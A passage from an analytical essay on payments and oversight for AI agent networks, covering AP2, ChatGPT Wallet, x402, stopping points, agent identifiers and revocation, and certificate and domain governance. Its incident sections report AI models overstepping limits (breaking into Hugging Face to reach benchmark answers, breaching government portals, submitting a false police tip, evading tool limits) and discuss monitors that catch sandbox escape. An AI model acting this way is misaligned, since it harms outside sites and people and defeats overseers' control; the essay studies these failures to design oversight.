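5. The hotel checks the purchase mandate, and the company that holds the traveller's payment details checks the payment mandate. If both meet the traveller's conditions, the payment goes through and the parties receive receipts.

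If the traveller is still present, the open mandates are unnecessary, because the traveller approves the final booking directly.

AP2 could often stop an agent from exceeding its instructions. A $700 booking would fail the check in step 5, and if a company let it through anyway, the records would show which company made the mistake. AP2 does much less about misunderstandings. If the open mandate contains the wrong dates and the traveller approves it without noticing, every signature will be valid and the charge will be harder to dispute.

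Dishonest sellers can also influence the assistant before anyone signs anything. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight of them as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated attacks that covered all eight, and conclude that a valid signature doesn't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found the same weakness in AP2's earlier design. Wagman suggests that mandates also record priorities and trade-offs, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That instruction would have made the assistant check before booking the wrong flights.

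AP2 provides evidence that can be used in a dispute but leaves the decision to others, because it doesn't change how card networks and issuers process payments. It had seen little use by the summer of 2026. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because they found no complete public deployment.

### OpenAI's two attempts

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, when OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT (Fortune, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, 2025). Under this protocol, ChatGPT sends the order to the seller's system, which returns the total. Once the user confirms, Stripe issues a payment token limited to that seller, a maximum amount and a short period. The seller charges the token and remains responsible for delivery, refunds and chargebacks, as with any other card sale.

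By March 2026, OpenAI had moved away from this checkout feature and toward helping people find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

OpenAI tried again on November 13, 2026, with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. In *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, Pogorelec (2026) explains that the user reviews the items and total before each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number, which the agent can use at an ordinary checkout. Sellers don't have to adopt a new protocol, but their fraud filters may still reject the payment.

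The approval also creates a record of what the user authorized, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) notes. The record protects the traveller if an agent buys without permission, but it helps the hotel if the traveller approved the wrong weekend. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says users keep their cards' existing protections "for eligible disputes", but those protections rarely cover such mistakes.

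For now, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use the wallet. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). If users stop approving each purchase, who pays for misunderstandings will matter much more.

### Visa, Mastercard and x402

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, helps stores recognize agents that Visa has approved. The agent signs its requests to a store, much as in Web Bot Auth, and indicates whether it is browsing or buying. The store checks the signature against a key in Visa's directory. Mastercard Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives each one tokens that stand in for the user's card. The issuer can then see which agent made the purchase. In both schemes, the purchase is still a card payment, so the card network's rules determine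 who bears the loss.

In the x402 system, which Coinbase introduced in 2025, the buyer's software responds to a service's price quote with a signed stablecoin payment, without using a card network. The signature proves that the wallet approved a certain amount for a certain recipient, but not that the wallet's owner wanted the purchase. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) examines this gap between an agent's shopping mandate and the wallet signature that moves the money. If the purchase was a mistake, the buyer depends on the seller to return the money.

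| Scheme | Can anyone implement the specification? | Who decides whether an agent or seller can take part? |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Yes | Sellers and payment companies choose which users' credentials or agent providers to trust |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Yes | The assistant's maker chooses sellers, and sellers need a payment processor |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Visa approves agents |
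| Mastercard Agent Pay | Partly | Mastercard registers agents |
| x402 | Yes | Nobody centrally: buyers need a funded wallet, and sellers an address |

Visa's published specification lets many companies build compatible software, but Visa still decides whose keys go in its directory. An independent developer could therefore implement the protocol perfectly and still not be enrolled.

The published volumes of purchases by agents are small. Visa reported in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of them. In March 2026, Banco Santander announced what it called the first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework (Dhaliwal, Gatto and Shah, 2026, *Agentic AI Use May Trigger Existing Consumer Finance Laws*). x402 handles many more transactions, but they involve little money. The payments that Ramji and colleagues analyzed averaged about 9 cents each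 and came to about $39,000 a day, roughly what a full 200-room hotel earns at $200 a night.

### Does liability centralize agent commerce?

These schemes suggest an argument against an open network. Someone has to cover the losses when agents' purchases go wrong, which takes capital to pay claims and data to predict them. Large networks have more of both, so buyers and sellers will prefer agents whose losses a large network covers, and the network will decide which agents to cover.

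Suppose one $500 booking in 1,000 goes wrong and the assistant's maker promises to cover the loss. A small maker that handles 1,000 bookings a year expects to pay $500, but it has to set aside about $2,000, four times as much, to be 99% sure of covering its losses. A maker that handles a million bookings a year expects to pay $500,000 and has to set aside about $537,000, only 7% more, for the same confidence.

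Small makers could reduce this disadvantage by buying insurance together. Size also helps less if many agents make the same mistake at once. If a faulty update makes a popular assistant misread the dates of 2% of a million bookings, the bill is $10 million, 20 times what its maker expected for the year. An insurer might therefore prefer to cover ten assistants built on different models instead of one assistant with ten times as many users.

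The card system also shows that the company that sets the rules needn't be the one that absorbs the losses. Only a few networks write the rules, while thousands of American banks and credit unions, many of them small, issue the cards and share fraud losses with acquirers and sellers. The system is centralized less because it needs capital than because the traveller's bank and an unfamiliar hotel's bank need a rule they will both obey.

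Wagman doubts that the companies now writing agent protocols will agree on such a rule, because each would prefer someone else to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association is more hopeful and suggests private rules that would bind developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. Card networks have been able to enforce private rules because a bank that rejects them can't issue or accept the network's cards. Nobody can exclude a company from an open protocol for refusing to pay refunds, so the protocol's users need another way to enforce the rule.

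Still, this advantage is smaller when the agent itself makes the mistake, because card networks don't yet guarantee that anyone will refund a booking the agent misunderstood. An independent insurer or assistant maker could offer that guarantee before they do.

### Where the argument is weaker

x402 handles millions of stablecoin payments in which the buyer bears any loss. This doesn't disprove the argument, because the risk is acceptable when a purchase costs 9 cents and the result arrives immediately, but few people would prepay $500 for a hotel room on the same terms. Escrow could protect them, but someone would have to decide when to release the money. Allen and colleagues find that cryptocurrencies are little used for payments generally, and that their supporters have not yet shown with numbers that cryptocurrencies serve agents better than the alternatives.

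The argument fails for low-value digital purchases. An agent that makes 1,000 payments of 9 cents a day spends $90, and if 2% of them are useless, its owner loses $1.80. A daily spending limit caps the damage even if the agent malfunctions. Cards are poorly suited to these payments. At Stripe's standard American price of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the fee on a 9-cent purchase would be more than three times the purchase price, while the fee on a $500 booking would be $14.80. An open network could serve this market well, though the Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may also use cheaper payment systems for larger purchases and leave consumers with less protection.

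Businesses that deal with each other regularly don't need a card network to divide their losses either. A hotel whose agent orders linen every week can negotiate the right to cancel any order within a day and to pay by invoice after delivery. If the agent orders 500 towels instead of 50, the supplier has good reason to take them back because it wants next week's order. Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts, so companies already rely on contracts, insurance and their banks' security procedures. This kind of trade can be decentralized, but it isn't fully open, since a new supplier has to negotiate a contract before its agent receives an order.

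The argument is strongest for consumers who pay strangers hundreds of dollars in advance, as travellers often do. Even for them, a legislature could set the common rule instead of a card network. In Britain, small banks as well as large ones must refund fraud victims who paid by ordinary bank transfer. A similar rule for agents' mistakes would let a traveller use an independent assistant without giving up protection. But every payment company serving such assistants would need enough money to pay the claims, and some small ones might decide the business wasn't worth the risk.

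## Where harmful agent activity can be stopped

A refund helps a traveller who paid for a nonexistent room, but it doesn't prevent the agent from selling that room again. That requires a *stopping point*, an actor or system that can halt the agent. The most serious objection to a decentralized network is that it would have too few stopping points.

The usefulness of a stopping point depends on four properties:

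- *Visibility*: it can see the harmful activity, or hear about it from someone who can.
- *Authority*: it has the legal right and the technical means to act.
- *Speed*: it can act before most of the harm occurs.
- *Coverage*: its action reaches enough of the network to matter.

A traveller who spots a fake hotel has no authority to shut it down, and a court that does rarely acts quickly. Slow responses are a particular problem with agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often can't supervise them in real time and have to set limits in advance.

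### Seven stopping points under three designs

Suppose a swindler's agent poses as a series of small hotels and collects deposits from travellers' AI assistants. The company that provides the agent's AI model can close the swindler's account. The host can switch off the machine running the agent, the issuer of the agent's identity can revoke that identity, and a directory can delist the agent. Companies that carry or filter traffic, such as Cloudflare, can block its requests. Payment networks can refuse its charges, and the sites and agents it contacts can refuse to deal with it.

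The table gives a rough judgment of which properties each would have.

| Stopping point | Platform-mediated | Federated | Fully decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All four, if the platform requires hosted models | All but coverage | All but coverage |
| Host | All four | All but coverage | Authority and speed, but none on a private machine |
| Identity issuer | All four | Authority and speed | None, if owners hold their own keys |
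| Directory | All four | Authority and speed | None, if agents pass addresses to one another |
| Traffic intermediary | All four | All but coverage | Authority and speed, for sites that use one |
| Payment network | All four, for paid activity | All but visibility, since it sees the payment but not the room | None, unless a stablecoin's issuer can freeze the money |
| Receiving site or agent | All but coverage | All but coverage | All but coverage |

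The platform does best because one company fills most of these roles, so it can use what it detects through its payment system to act in its directory. But the platform has fewer independent stopping points than the table suggests, because most of them fail together if the company misjudges the swindler.

Sites that receive agents' requests are equally able to block harmful ones under all three designs. A hotel, for example, can refuse a request no matter who runs the network, but doing so protects only that hotel.

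### The safety argument and the events of 2026

The safety argument against decentralization has four premises:

1. Some agents will do serious harm.
2. Halting them requires stopping points.
3. Decentralization removes stopping points or scatters them among many operators.
4. Other safeguards don't make up for the loss.

If all four are true, a decentralized network will be more dangerous than one that a platform controls.

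There is already good evidence that agents can do serious harm. On July 11, 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that OpenAI was testing the models on 898 problems about exploiting software flaws, and the models reached a database containing the solutions. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but didn't access individuals' medical records.

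Neither case involved an open network of agents. The agents came from one of the best-funded AI companies, so control by a powerful company doesn't guarantee safety. Still, these incidents show what agents can do, and criminals use agents too.

Halting such agents requires points where others can intervene, because agents don't reliably stop themselves. In one of Anthropic's security tests, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system wasn't part of the exercise, Fortune (2026) reports. But Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after Anthropic edited the transcript of another incident to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

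### Models that nobody can switch off

Some ways to stop harmful agents would be missing even without decentralization. For example, anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, and its developer can't see what a copy does or switch it off once it's on someone else's hardware.

Hugging Face benefited from this when it investigated the July break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent the attack records to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Forkast reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released the model in June under a license that lets anyone use it.

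A swindler can run an open-weight model no matter how many companies control the network. The network's design has more effect on whom the agent can reach. A platform can keep the agent away from its customers by refusing it an account, while on an open network the agent can contact anyone who hasn't blocked it. Any safety comparison of open networks and platforms should therefore include open-weight models on both sides. People often compare an open network with a world in which providers control every agent, which makes decentralization look worse than it is.

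### A false tip and an 81-day delay

Anthropic's experience shows both the value and the limits of having a single operator. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or fee, and getting around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

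In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip about "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

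Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28. The police say Anthropic told them nine days after that, on October 7, while Anthropic gives the date as October 8. The police called the delay unacceptable. They hadn't known about the tip until then because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

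Anthropic had authority over all the relevant agents, and it turned off live internet access for every internal evaluation until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. The problem was seeing what the agent was doing, even though it was running in Anthropic's own test. The receiving site prevented the harm, apparently without anyone there knowing that an AI had written the tip.

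Suspending tests is also much easier than suspending a product. If the same flaw had appeared in an assistant with millions of paying users, Anthropic could still have turned off the assistant's internet access, but it would have had a strong commercial reason to wait. A central operator's power to stop agents is useful only if the operator is willing to use it even when doing so hurts its business.

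Other discoveries were also slow. Anthropic first reviewed more than 141,000 test records and disclosed three break-ins, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). After it searched 481 million transcripts, the total was four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Australia's prime minister said the government learned of OpenAI's breaches almost three months after they happened.

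### The same event with 200 operators

Suppose 200 independent operators use the same agent software, with the same gap in its instructions. Together they run 10 million tasks, 50,000 each, and one task in 100,000 produces a false tip. That makes 100 false tips in total, and about 79 operators will have at least one in their records.

Detection could be faster with many operators than with one. If each of those 79 has a 5% chance of noticing its false tip in a given week, the chance that at least one does is about 98% (1 − 0.95⁷⁹). A single company whose monitoring ignores form submissions could miss all 100. But this advantage disappears if the operators all use the same monitoring software and it also ignores form submissions.

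Stopping the activity would be harder. The operator that discovers the problem has to warn 199 others, including some it may never have heard of. If each has a 90% chance of acting within a day, about 20 will still be running the faulty software the next day.

That may be good enough for false tips, since most of the harm has stopped, but not when one remaining agent can do most of the damage or when the damage happens within hours. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a malicious software package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

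The police would also have trouble finding out who was responsible. The model left the tip's name and contact fields empty, so the police depended on Anthropic to come forward. With 200 operators, each could reasonably assume that someone else's agent had sent the tip.

### What receiving sites can do alone

If decentralization weakens other stopping points, receiving sites will have to stop more harmful activity themselves. A capable site can do this, as Hugging Face did. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and it shut the attackers out after two days without knowing whose models they were. Its own AI agents then examined more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, which it says would normally take days. OpenAI did not confirm that its models were responsible until five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

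Most sites aren't this capable. None of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed before Anthropic contacted them, even though the models used basic techniques. A family guesthouse probably wouldn't notice a break-in either. Leaving security to receiving sites would therefore protect large companies much better than small ones, and might push small ones to buy protection from the same few security companies.

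Safeguards in the agents themselves can also help stop harmful activity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But only operators that want this safeguard will install it. Anthropic also acknowledges that training models to behave well isn't yet enough on its own.

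### Identifiers, records and revocation

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and various co-authors have proposed ways for many independent parties to trace and stop agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The Philadelphia police could have used an instance's identifier to trace the tip to the particular test and the company running it. An identifier for the model would have shown only that the tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which a huge number of people use.

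Existing identifiers don't work well for tracing activity to a particular agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the access tokens websites commonly issue can't link an agent's activity across sites or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. IP addresses don't reliably identify a particular agent instance either. The paper compares agent IDs to the process IDs in an operating system, which let a user close one faulty program without shutting down the computer.

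On an open network, identifiers would support a stop like this:

1. A hotel receives a harmful request and reports the agent's identifier to its issuer.
2. The issuer asks the operator for the agent's records.
3. If the evidence is good enough, the issuer revokes the identifier.
4. Other hotels check the issuer's list before they deal with an agent, and refuse this one.

A shared revocation list lets many sites act on a problem that one site discovers, without requiring one company to run the whole network. But revocation only affects sites that check the list, and it doesn't switch off the agent. If hotel sites check once a day, some may keep accepting a revoked agent for up to 24 hours. Sites would also have to refuse agents without identifiers.

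According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators need records of all of an agent's inputs and outputs, along with times and identifiers for the user, the session and each component. Developers would keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation required it. Incident reports could omit personal information, while investigators could still see the fuller logs.

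These records would be very sensitive. If a traveller's assistant used one identifier with a hotel, a clinic and a political organization, anyone who combined their logs could track the traveller across all three. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use leaked logs to find valuable targets. Issuing a different identifier for each site would reduce the tracking, but then some trusted party would have to know which identifiers belonged to the same assistant.

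Keeping logs is easier for a large company than for a volunteer running one server. A strict logging requirement would make agent activity more visible but drive out some of the small operators that make a network decentralized.

### Safety rules for a whole population of agents

Stopping one agent may not be enough if it has already passed its work to others. Suppose an assistant hires three agents and each of them hires three more, so 12 others are working on the task. If each hiring has a 90% chance of leaving a record that an overseer can follow, the overseer will find about ten of the 12 (3 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.81). The other two will continue working.

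Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind address this problem as part of a larger plan in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They worry that many limited agents could together become as capable as an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any task that people routinely do. People might not notice, because each agent would still look limited on its own.

They propose a market for agents with several ways to intervene:

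- *Identity.* Each agent has a cryptographic identifier in a central directory, tied to a verified legal owner. This also applies to agents that other agents create.
- *Revocation.* The market can quickly cancel a harmful agent's credentials and freeze money it has deposited.
- *Interruption.* Authorized overseers can halt an agent and trace the tasks it has delegated. They can also safely restart it if the halt was a mistake.
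- *Circuit breakers.* Automatic systems respond to warning signs such as a sudden surge in transactions. They might begin by slowing particular agents, and in an emergency they could pause all nonessential activity.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a population of agents might be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can regulate the dealings between agents without understanding what happens inside each one. That advantage holds only if someone can see those dealings. On a network where agents connect directly and encrypt their messages, an overseer might not see the surge that should trigger a circuit breaker.

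The proposal resembles a regulated stock exchange more than the web. The market would be separate from the open internet, with controlled connections between them, and agents would need a verified owner to enter. Whoever ran the central directory could exclude anyone. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone could capture this infrastructure, and call for a balance between centralized and decentralized oversight.

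Some of these measures would still work on an open network. For instance, independent operators could agree to slow down unfamiliar agents when fraud reports rose above a certain level. A complete pause would require nearly all operators to cooperate and to agree on who could order it.

### How authorities disrupted a peer-to-peer botnet

Authorities have halted harmful activity on a decentralized network before. Gameover Zeus, which appeared in 2011, was a *botnet*, a group of infected computers that criminals control remotely. It had between 500,000 and a million computers and stole bank logins. The FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million. The computers passed instructions to one another, so police couldn't shut the botnet down just by seizing a central server.

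In June 2014, authorities from more than ten countries acted together. US courts authorized the FBI to redirect the infected computers to a government-controlled server, which cut them off from the criminals. Security companies assisted with the technical work, and internet providers helped customers clean their machines. By mid-July, the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%, according to the US Justice Department. But a new version of the malware had already appeared, and the alleged leader remained free in Russia.

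The operation shows that many organizations can together supply the authority and coverage that none has alone. But it came almost three years after the botnet appeared, and a response that slow to harmful agents would be of little use to someone whose money they took in the first hour.

An open network of agents should in one respect be easier to police than a botnet, which exists to commit crimes, because most of the network's operators would be legitimate businesses with reasons to help. They could agree in advance on emergency contacts, a common format for reports, and the evidence needed for a revocation. This could make the response much faster, though it wouldn't help with operators who refused to cooperate.

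### When the central control is the problem

Central stopping points can fail everywhere at once. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file in Cloudflare's bot management system disrupted ChatGPT, X and many other services for about three hours. Anthropic's four test incidents also had a common source. The Next Web reports that they all came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, and Axios attributes the internet connection to a misunderstanding between that partner and Anthropic.

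Tomašev and colleagues favor several layers of defense, but stress that these work best when they fail for different reasons. If three independent safeguards each miss 20% of harmful agents, 0.8% get past all three (0.2³). If one company runs all three and the same mistake makes them miss the same agents, up to 20% get through.

Attackers can also take over a central control. In July 2020, intruders gained access to Twitter's internal tools and targeted 130 accounts, including those of Barack Obama and Elon Musk, to promote a cryptocurrency scam. An intruder with similar access to a central agent directory could redirect travellers' payments or revoke every honest hotel's identity.

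Governments can use these controls too, sometimes for good reasons. PBS reported that Anthropic disabled a new AI model after a White House security directive. But a company can obey an unjustified order as quickly as a justified one. Private companies can also act without a court's approval. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret US diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of anything. WikiLeaks said this cut its revenue by 95%.

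Attempts to block harmful activity can also block innocent people. In February 2011, US authorities seized the domain mooo.com during an operation against child sexual abuse material. About 84,000 websites used addresses under that domain, and most had nothing to do with the investigation. For a few days, their visitors saw a notice linking the sites to child pornography. The filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigation also blocked legitimate work, and Hugging Face got around them only because a model outside the providers' control was available.

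False alarms matter more when harmful agents are rare. Suppose 100 of a million agents are harmful, and a central detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would halt 95 harmful agents and about 10,000 lawful ones. The lawful agents could still book elsewhere if only a single hotel used the detector, but they couldn't book anywhere if it controlled a universal identity system.

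The safety argument is therefore weakest for ordinary fraud, where a few hours' delay in stopping it costs some travellers their deposits, which insurance can repay. Local refusals, shared warnings and revocation with a right of appeal can prevent much of that harm. The argument is strongest for harm that spreads within hours and can't be undone, such as an attack on a hospital's computers. A temporary halt on weak evidence may then be justified, if someone other than the company that ordered it can quickly lift it.

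## Mixed arrangements with open protocols and a few trusted operators

In a mixed arrangement, anyone may implement the protocol, but a small set of operators vouches for participants and can expel them. This falls between a platform that can halt every participant and a network with no such control. The web already works this way: anyone can put up a website, but browsers warn visitors away unless a recognized company has certified it, and the company that rented out the site's domain name can disable that name.

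Some platforms also publish a protocol and vouch for participants, so that description isn't enough to tell the two apart. A mixed arrangement also has to pass three tests:

- *Exit.* Participants can move to another operator and keep their identity and records.
- *Expulsion.* Operators expel participants only under published rules, and someone else hears appeals.
- *Entry.* New operators can join by meeting published requirements.

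A typical booking platform fails all three. A hotel that leaves loses its reviews, the platform decides whether its own suspensions were fair, and no other company can vouch for hotels on the platform.

### How Chrome removed a certificate authority

A website's *certificate* is a file that links its domain to its cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. A browser accepts the signature only if the authority is on a list that the browser's maker keeps.

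Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires certificate authorities to apply for a place on Chrome's trusted list, pass a full audit every year and report their failures in public. A forum of authorities and browser makers writes the basic rules, and no member can grant exceptions to them, but Google enforces its own policy "at its sole discretion".

Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecom company, issued certificates for the government's websites. In March 2024 it reported that 6,450 of them had a field filled in incorrectly. It had five days to cancel them under the rules but took about eight weeks. In May it found a wrong country code in another 12,911 certificates and took about five weeks to cancel those. A deputy minister told Taiwan's Control Yuan (2026), a government watchdog, that more than 6,000 government sites had to install the replacements themselves.

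Google announced on May 30, 2025 that Chrome would stop trusting Chunghwa's new certificates from August 1. Focus Taiwan reports that an official at the digital ministry blamed poor management and saw "no security concerns". The errors were probably harmless, but an authority that needs eight weeks to cancel a certificate with such errors may be just as slow to cancel a dangerous one.

The Control Yuan puts Chrome's share of the browser market at 72%, so the affected sites couldn't ignore the decision. The government had 11,409 valid certificates that May. The Control Yuan says they would all have failed on August 1, but under Google's phase-out rules, certificates issued before the cutoff keep working until they expire. Jing and Chen (2025) report in *CHT completes Google certificate renewal, aims to restore trust list by 2Q26* that Chunghwa finished reissuing its customers' certificates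 a week before the deadline, valid for up to a year.

The ministry also paid another authority NT$83 million (roughly $2.5 million) for two years of backup certificates, though it says it had already planned to. The backups didn't take over automatically, so each site's staff had to switch to them by hand. The Control Yuan found no actual damage but considered the staff time spent too large to estimate.

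Certificates pass the exit test because a website's identity is its domain, which it keeps when it changes certificate authorities. Chrome could therefore stop trusting an authority without shutting out the websites that used it.

New organizations can also become certificate authorities. The nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates in 2015, with early help from an established authority whose signature browsers already accepted, and became the largest authority. It is much harder to become a browser maker whose list of trusted authorities matters.

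Certificates only partly pass the expulsion test, because the rules are public but no independent body can overrule Google. An expelled authority can reapply, and Chunghwa has asked Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to accept a new root certificate. Its public request, *Add Chunghwa Telecom CHT TrustRoot CA*, was open in January 2026. But removals also spread to other software, as when OpenJDK, the project that develops the Java programming platform, decided to reject certificates issued under Chunghwa's existing roots after March 17, 2026, in line with Google and Mozilla.

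Large certificate authorities are harder to remove. Mozilla postponed a step in removing Symantec because many popular sites still used its certificates (*Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, 2018). They made up more than 1% of the top million sites, according to The Register (2018). Mozilla also eased its timetable for Chunghwa after the company and the ministry warned of disruption to government services, according to DIGITIMES.

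### How often registrars suspend a domain

A hotel rents its domain name from a *registrar*, such as GoDaddy. A *registry* runs everything under one ending, such as .com. Either can suspend the name, which makes the hotel's website, email and any agent at that address unreachable. Since April 2024, contracts with ICANN have required both to act on well-evidenced reports of phishing, malware and similar abuse. A complaint about a registrar's customer goes roughly like this:

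1. Someone reports the name to the registrar, with evidence.
2. The registrar investigates. It can suspend the name, or ask the customer to fix the problem if, for example, a hacker has taken over an honest site.
3. If the registrar does nothing, the person can complain to ICANN.
4. ICANN checks whether the registrar met its obligations. It doesn't decide whether the name is abusive, but it can ultimately end the registrar's accreditation.

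Registrars often suspend domains once they have a report they can act on. The registrar NiceNIC (2026) received complaints about 10,314 domains in April 2026 and suspended 79% of them, with an average response time of two days. It later restored 350 (4.3%) of the suspended domains. NiceNIC reported these figures about itself, and it may have restored a domain either because the suspension was a mistake or because the owner had fixed the problem.

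Complaints to ICANN look far less successful. From July 2025 to June 2026, ICANN closed 97% of abuse complaints as invalid, though not necessarily because they were false. In ICANN's breakdown by type of abuse (2026), the registrar had already suspended the name in 45% of the invalid phishing complaints, and another 41% lacked evidence that anyone had reported the name to the registrar or registry first. ICANN resolved about 17 phishing cases a month with registrars, and about 11 of them ended in suspension.

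Slow takedowns are a bigger problem. The DNS Research Federation's *DNS Abuse Mitigation Report* (2025) found that registrars and registries disabled only 20% of phishing and malware domains within 24 hours in early 2025, up from 13% the previous September. They disabled 55% within seven days, and a fake hotel can collect many deposits in that time.

Domain names do well on exit, since a hotel can move its name to another registrar, though not to another registry. They also pass the entry test, because any company that meets ICANN's requirements can apply to become a registrar. Expulsion is the weak point, as with certificates, because the owner of a wrongly suspended name usually has to persuade the registrar that suspended it or go to court.

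### Directories, names and lists for agents

Three kinds of proposal would bring a similar arrangement to agents. In a *federated directory*, independent directories exchange entries, so a hotel can join one and appear in several. The official MCP registry comes close, because other directories can copy its entries and apply their own filters. *Domain-based names* make an agent's identity part of its owner's domain, as A2A's agent cards and the Agent Name Service do. With *industry-run lists*, a company such as Visa or Cloudflare decides which agents to vouch for.

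| Arrangement | Who can remove an agent | Exit | Expulsion | Entry | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP registry and directories that copy it | The registry's maintainers, and each directory for its own users | Yes, for names tied to the owner's domain | Partly: public rules, but the maintainers judge their own decisions | Yes | 21,643 servers in August 2026, many of them tools |
| Domain-based agent names | Registrars and registries | Yes, between registrars | Partly, as for any domain | Yes | 934 valid A2A cards in one 2026 count |
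| Card networks' lists | Visa or Mastercard | No: approval by one doesn't carry over | The network decides | No, within each network | Hundreds of purchases through Visa and its partners by December 2025 |
| Cloudflare's list of verified bots | Cloudflare, though each site can overrule it | Partly: operators keep their keys but not their status | Cloudflare decides | Yes: competitors can publish lists | Yes, on a network that serves about a fifth of websites |

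The most open arrangements have the least power over agents. Removal from the MCP registry makes a server harder to find, but anyone who has its address can still use it. Cloudflare's list has more effect because many websites act on it, but it is also more like a platform.

In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer proposes a common standard called Know Your Agent, loosely modeled on banks' identity checks. An agent's credentials would show which agent it is, whom it acts for, and what that person or company has allowed it to do. Records of its behavior would let others check whether it stayed within those limits. No such standard is in general use yet, although the card networks' schemes contain parts of it.

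### Do trusted operators become gatekeepers?

Chaffer warns that if agents need central registries to prove their identity and trustworthiness, a few institutions will decide which agents can act. Chaffer proposes instead that agents carry their credentials from place to place.

Certificates show why this remedy is incomplete. They have a standard format, and a website can get one from many authorities, but a certificate doesn't help if visitors' browsers don't recognize its issuer. In a network of agents, assistant makers would choose which operators to trust, as browser makers do for certificates. If the traveller's assistant comes with a list of five trusted directories, it will rarely find a hotel listed only in a sixth, even if the hotel's credentials are portable. The decentralizers' objection therefore applies most strongly to the companies that choose the trusted operators, which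 may be the same few that already make the most popular assistants.

### Do many operators respond too slowly?

Safety advocates have the opposite worry, and the domain name system gives them good evidence. Rose and Aaron (2026) counted 16.8 million domains on security blocklists, 20% of all domains created in the year they studied. Five registrars accounted for half of them, and at one registrar, 88% of new registrations were on blocklists. Rose and Aaron call the industry's efforts against criminals who buy domains at scale "partial and far from effective".

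ICANN rarely expels registrars, though in theory expelling a few bad ones would help a lot. In the first 20 months of the new rules, it opened 463 investigations under them and issued four formal notices of breach, according to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). It didn't suspend or terminate any registrar under those rules in the year to May 2026. Its investigations did lead to action against more than 25,000 abusive names, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). ICANN depends mainly on fees from domain registrations, which may make it more reluctant than Google to expel an operator.

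Blocklists may also be wrong. A contributor to an ICANN mailing list (2026) objected that calling a domain malicious because it is on a blocklist relies on "third party rumor" instead of direct evidence. The true number of abusive domains could be lower than 16.8 million, though it is probably still far higher than the number covered by ICANN's investigations.

The DNS Research Federation also found that registries made most of the removals within the first day and the first week. There are fewer registries than registrars, and each registry can act on every domain name under its ending. This supports the safety advocates' view that having a few operators with wide reach helps.

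### Rules that could answer both objections

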